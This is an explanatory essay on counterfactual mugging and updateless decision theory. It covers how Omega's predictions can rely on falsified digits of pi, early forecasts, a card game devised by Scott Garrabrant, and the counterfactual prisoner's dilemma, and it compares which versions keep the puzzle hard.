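*Doubts about Updatelessness* applies the game to an idealized reasoner called a universal inductor. An inductor assigns probabilities to statements much as a betting market does. The traders are programs, one for every pattern that a reasonably fast program can detect, and a statement's market price is the inductor's probability for it. A universal inductor starts with no mathematical facts, but we can show it the opening digits of π and have it assign probabilities to later ones.

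*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why a powerful inductor will predict the later digits correctly. An endless string of π's digits has a much shorter description than a string that matches π for a very long time and then departs from it, so an inductor that favours short descriptions predicts that the string will continue as π does.

Suppose Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. The inductor already knows the digit when it chooses its policy. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth almost $2, because the inductor is practically sure that Omega will never really ask. If the digit is 0, the same policy is worth about −$1, so the inductor refuses. It therefore gets the $2 whenever the digit is 1 and never actually pays the $1. If it sees a 0 where it knows there should be a 1, it concludes that it is inside Omega's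 model and pays.

The result concerns an inductor with unlimited time to calculate, while the game uses digits that the chooser can't work out in advance. But the result still shows that Omega can't ask a sufficiently capable copy about a false digit and expect it to behave as if the digit were real.

Omega might try to prevent this by making the copy's calculation come out wrong. The post argues that an inductor is very hard to fool because its traders calculate the digit in so many ways. Some use well-known methods, some use methods that nobody has invented yet, some encrypt their calculations, and some check themselves constantly and report an error if any bit has been tampered with. If Omega falsifies one calculation, the others will give a different result. Omega then has to falsify those too, along with everything connected to them, and eventually all of mathematics, whereas in the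 coin version it only had to say "tails".

Omega could change only the most obvious calculations. The post shows the problem with this by comparing two inductors, A and B. Most of A's traders calculate the digit in obscure ways that Omega overlooks, while most of B's use methods that Omega finds and alters. The real digit is 1, so Omega wants to know what each inductor would do if the digit were 0. Its model of B believes the digit is 0, sees nothing to gain, and refuses to pay. Its model of A still believes the digit is 1, infers that it is in a model, and pays. Omega therefore rewards A and not B, although both inductors knew the digit and had the same policy.

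The post calls this problem unfair because Omega rewards an agent's "ritual of cognition" instead of what it does. *Decision Theories* defended Newcomb's problem against a similar charge by arguing that only the foreseen act matters. Omega could say the same here, since one model paid and the other refused. But a forecast is normally about how you would behave in a situation that could arise, and neither inductor could have been in a world where the digit was 0. The post compares this to somebody who models you as believing the moon is about to hit the Earth and acts on what the model does. You probably can't control that version of yourself, and it is unreasonable to expect you to have a good policy for it.

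### Which facts to learn before choosing a policy

An updateless agent can still respond to what it learns, and *Doubts about Updatelessness* has an example in which looking first pays.

Omega will play the $2 and $1 game over a random bit. Before that, you may look at an auxiliary bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and matches the second bit three times in four. If you don't look and always pay, you can expect

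0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

If you look and see a 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If you see a 0, it is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so you should refuse and get nothing. Looking is therefore worth

0.5 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.625

This holds only if Omega's model of you sees the same auxiliary bit as you do. Suppose that whenever Omega models you, it sets the auxiliary bit to 0. If you look and see a 1, your answer no longer affects what Omega does, so you refuse. If you see a 0, paying is worth −$0.25 as before, so you refuse again. You end up with nothing in either case. Someone who chose a policy before looking could have decided to pay only on seeing a 0, which would have earned

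0.5 × $2 − 0.375 × $1 = $0.625

The post concludes that you should learn everything that stays the same in Omega's counterfactual before choosing a policy. In terms of honesty, you can safely update on anything Omega would truthfully tell its model, and should set aside only the facts it would falsify. The proof applies the usual result that free information never hurts to policies instead of acts. The post notes that this proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite cover inductors.

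### A forecast made before anyone knows the digit

A comment under *Doubts about Updatelessness* says that counterfactual mugging doesn't require spoofing at all, and gives an example. It concerns digit number 10¹⁰ of π. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about whether this digit is odd or even in 10⁵ steps of computation, and that anybody can work it out in 10¹⁰⁰ steps. (Computers have in fact long since passed the ten-billionth digit, so a real game would need a later one.) The game goes like this:

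1. At time *t*, everyone, including Omega, has only 10⁵ steps. Omega sets *p*, its probability that you will pay $1 later if the digit turns out to be odd.
2. At a later time *t*′, everyone has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and can work out the digit.
3. If the digit is even, Omega tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and gives you $10 on heads.
4. If the digit is odd, you may pay Omega $1.

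If you are sure to pay when the digit is odd, and Omega can tell, then *p* is 1 and you can expect

0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50

If you are sure to refuse, and Omega can tell, *p* is 0 and your expected gain is zero. Omega doesn't have to be especially perceptive, because paying is the better policy as long as *p* is more than 0.1 higher for people who pay than for people who refuse.

When you face the choice, the digit is odd, and you can check this. Omega has already set *p*, and paying will only cost you a dollar. Nobody has told you anything false, or told anyone that the digit is odd when it is even. Omega had to consider the possibility that the digit is odd, but it did so before it knew the answer, just as we can now consider the possibility that the twin prime conjecture is true. In the earlier versions, Omega already knows the answer when it considers what you would have done, so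 it has to put a statement it knows is false into its model.

This version also removes a worry some readers had about the earlier ones. If Omega knows the digits of π, it could deliberately choose an even one and make money from everyone who pays, so the follow-up post has to stipulate that Omega decides to play regardless of the digit. Here, Omega knows no more about the outcome than you do when it sets *p*. It could write *p* down and show it to you later, although you would still have to trust that it would have paid.

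The example is honest only if Omega estimates *p* without talking to a copy. If it ran a copy at time *t* and announced "the digit is odd", it would have no reason to believe its claim, which would be false half the time. Asking the copy what it would do *if* the digit were odd would be truthful but unreliable, as it was with the coin. The comment suggests that Omega might be an inductor, which could estimate *p* from your source code much as it estimates the chance that a digit is odd. So this version needs both an early forecast and one of the methods that don't involve talking to a copy. With such a method, the coin version could be honest too if Omega made its forecast before the toss.

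With so little time to calculate, Omega has to rely on what is easy to see about you. If you are so hard to read that it sets *p* at 0.5 whatever you will do, you can expect $2.50 if you refuse and only $2.00 if you pay. A commenter under *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (Chris_Leong 2018) describes an agent that deals with this by settling its policy "early in logical time", before it has done much calculation, so that even a weak predictor can tell what it will do. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a procedure for this, in which an inductor that has run only briefly picks a policy for using the results of a longer-running inductor. According to the post, this handles several of the problems that seem to need updateless reasoning, but probably doesn't offer the insight we would want from a real solution.

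### A poker game

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski, devised a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to your opponent. The opponent, who is in another room, then states a probability *p* that your card is high. You lose *p*² dollars whatever the card is. The opponent loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high.

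The opponent's penalties make it best for them to report *p* honestly. If the true probability is *h*, their expected loss is (1 − *h*)*p*² + *h*(1 − *p*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *h*. You play only once, your opponent is very good at reasoning about you, and your card is low. If you show it, *p* will be 0 and you will lose nothing.

But if you always show a low card, the opponent will know that your card is high whenever you don't show it. The table gives the losses for both policies, assuming that the opponent knows which one you follow and that you never show a high card.

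| Policy | Loss if the card is low | Loss if the card is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a low card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Mixing the two doesn't help. If you show a low card with probability *r*, the chance that a hidden card is high is 1/(2 − *r*), and your average loss is 1/(2(2 − *r*)) dollars, which rises steadily from 25 cents to 50 cents as *r* goes from 0 to 1.

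CDT and EDT both recommend that a player with a low card show it, because the high card he might have drawn no longer matters. An updateless player keeps it hidden. This loses him 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved him 75 cents if he had drawn a high card.

Garrabrant likes this version because it removes the predictor's agency. Nobody asks you for anything, whereas someone asked for $100 might suspect Omega of a trick. You can see the card, and your opponent only wants to estimate a probability correctly. He adds that people should remember the game when they are tempted to think that someone who will "neither confirm nor deny" something must have an important secret. If you refuse to comment only when you have something to hide, your refusal reveals that you are hiding something.

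The opponent doesn't have to deceive anybody. When you don't show your card, she doesn't know whether it is low, so she has to ask whether you would have shown a low one. Human poker players often ask themselves such questions without building a copy of anyone. If she did run a copy of you and deal it a low card when yours was high, she would be in the same position as Omega in the original problem, but the rules don't require this.

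In this game, you have reason to hide a low card only if your opponent can read you well. Suppose that half of all players always show low cards, half never do, and your opponent can tell which kind you are with probability R. If she states her probabilities correctly given this, hiding low cards does better on average only when R is above about 0.86. In counterfactual mugging with Nesov's stakes, an R of 0.505 was enough, which is barely better than chance.

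### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

*The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging that two LessWrong users discovered independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

If you would pay on both results, you end up with $9,900 however the coin lands, and if you would refuse on both, you get nothing. If you would pay only on heads, you lose $100 on heads and win $10,000 on tails. As in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of your two possible selves does better by refusing, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse.

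This version still involves a false statement if Omega forecasts by running copies. Omega now needs a forecast after every toss, not only after heads, so it has to tell a copy the wrong result in every game. The either-or wording would still avoid the false statement, as would a forecast made before the toss by some means other than a copy, but neither remedy depends on the symmetry.

One commenter shows that a coin can raise the same problem as a digit of π. If the universe is deterministic, a coin that lands heads could have landed tails only if the laws of physics or the starting conditions had been different, or if something unphysical had happened. Suppose Omega models the other result crudely, by giving the coin some extra spin with no physical cause. If you watch the coin closely, you will notice the extra spin, so you can pay only when you see it and collect the full $10,000 without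 ever paying in reality. The copy in *Doubts about Updatelessness* does much the same when it notices a wrong digit. A coin is easier for Omega to falsify only because people rarely examine how it landed.

The thought experiment was designed to attack the principle that you should consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. People who follow it refuse on both heads and tails, so they lose $9,900 in whichever world is real. This counts against the principle, but it doesn't show that you should pay in the original mugging. A critic in the comments argues that paying in the symmetrical version benefits your actual self, because your choice on heads is correlated with your choice on tails, which determines whether you get $10,000. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem reasons the same way, and an EDT agent that sees the correlation also pays. Paying in the original mugging doesn't benefit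 anyone real.

The author accepts that you could consistently pay on one coin outcome and refuse on the other. He suggests asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that willingness to pay on one outcome wouldn't automatically carry over to the other. This would weaken the evidential reason for paying, though probably not by much when $10,000 is at stake.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) adds a penalty for predicted refusal. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks you for $1. If it predicted that you wouldn't have paid, Omega does you a million dollars' worth of damage. One commenter said he would refuse, because only a hypothetical version of himself could suffer. Another replied that the first commenter had just told everyone he would also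 refuse if the coin landed the other way, so Omega would predict this and the damage would be real.

The reply is correct, but changing the prize to a punishment raises a new issue. A reader points out that some people who would accept Omega's offers would refuse on principle to give in to threats, since paying encourages more threats. The author responds by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that Omega will never do this again.

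### Which versions keep the puzzle hard

The table applies the three tests for the force of the puzzle. The last column makes a comparison with Nesov's Omega, which makes no mistakes.

| Version | Does anyone get a falsehood? | Do the theories disagree? | Does the chooser know the discouraging fact? | Is the prediction as reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of π, altered copy | Yes, the copy | Yes | Yes | No, it depends on which calculations Omega alters |
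| Digit of π, early forecast without a copy | No | Yes, if the updateless agent chooses its policy before calculating | Yes, and can check it | No, Omega has little time to calculate |
| Poker game | No, unless the opponent runs copies | Yes | Yes, the card is visibly low | Only if the opponent reads you almost perfectly |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, with a copy | Yes, in every game | Partly, since EDT can recommend paying | No, neither result of the toss is a loss | Yes |

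The early forecast and the poker game show that a mugging can be hard without deceiving anybody. In both, the theories still disagree and you still know that you have lost. Both involve some loss of reliability, but less than it might seem, because we can stipulate a chooser whose policy is obvious from a glance at his source code. An Omega with little time will then be almost as accurate as one with plenty.

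### Is paying just keeping a commitment?

Someone who thinks you should refuse in the original mugging might say that the honest versions are easier because they bring back an ordinary reason to pay. In the version with the early forecast, nobody knows the digit for a time. If you hear about the game then and can sign a contract that Omega will see before it sets *p*, you should sign even under CDT, because the contract causes *p* to rise and is worth $4.50. This is like Omega offering the gamble openly before a coin toss, which nobody finds puzzling.

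*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes the same point with an AI that has to write a second program to face the mugging over the millionth digit of π. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the second program will be able to, and any money goes to the AI. When the AI decides whether the program will pay, it is accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so it writes a program that pays. For the program, once it has calculated the digit, this is like having to hand over money because 2 + 2 = 4. A participant in the discussion distinguishes what kind of AI to write from what decision theory to follow yourself, and thinks the second question is much harder. MacAskill similarly distinguished choosing what to be from choosing what to do.

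But Omega can make the early forecast and set *p* without telling you about the game, then explain the rules only at time *t*′, when you have already worked out that the digit is odd. Omega says nothing false by waiting, and you never had a chance to commit to paying. You are then in the same position as the person in Nesov's story, who learns of the game and the result together. If paying is right in that position, the reason can't be that you actually made a commitment.

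*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a case that is even harder to explain as commitment. A predictor is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know a certain bit, which the agent does know. The agent can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 if the bit is 0. The predictor considers both values of the bit possible, so it doesn't have to suppose anything it knows to be false.

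Suppose the bit is 0 and the agent has always known this, so it never had an earlier self that would have welcomed the deal. Taking the $5 then makes sense only if the agent gives weight to a possibility that was open for the predictor but never for the agent. Because the agent always knew the bit, it can't be accused of merely keeping a commitment. But this also removes the best argument for giving up the money, which was that the agent would have wanted to before it knew. Someone who refuses can fairly ask why the predictor's ignorance should affect their decision.

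The related worry about reputation applies mainly to the poker game. If you play every week, hiding your low cards teaches your opponent that a hidden card means little, which saves you money later. CDT can recommend hiding them for that reason, just as it can recommend that a government department always refuse to comment. Garrabrant rules out this reason by having you play only once. Your opponent could still know you well without having played you before, because she might have studied people like you, or read your source code if you are a program.

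Repetition also raises the question of whose ignorance should count, and when. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, nothing you learn helps with the next toss. But a discussion under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that if Omega keeps asking about the same digit of π, you might work it out on the thousandth day, and you would have refused if Omega had made its first offer after that. An updateless agent therefore needs to know how far back to go. If it goes back to a time before it could do any arithmetic, it may pay even when the coin is replaced by the question of whether 0 is even. The game with the early forecast sets a definite date, time *t*, because your policy can affect *p* only through what Omega could work out about you then.
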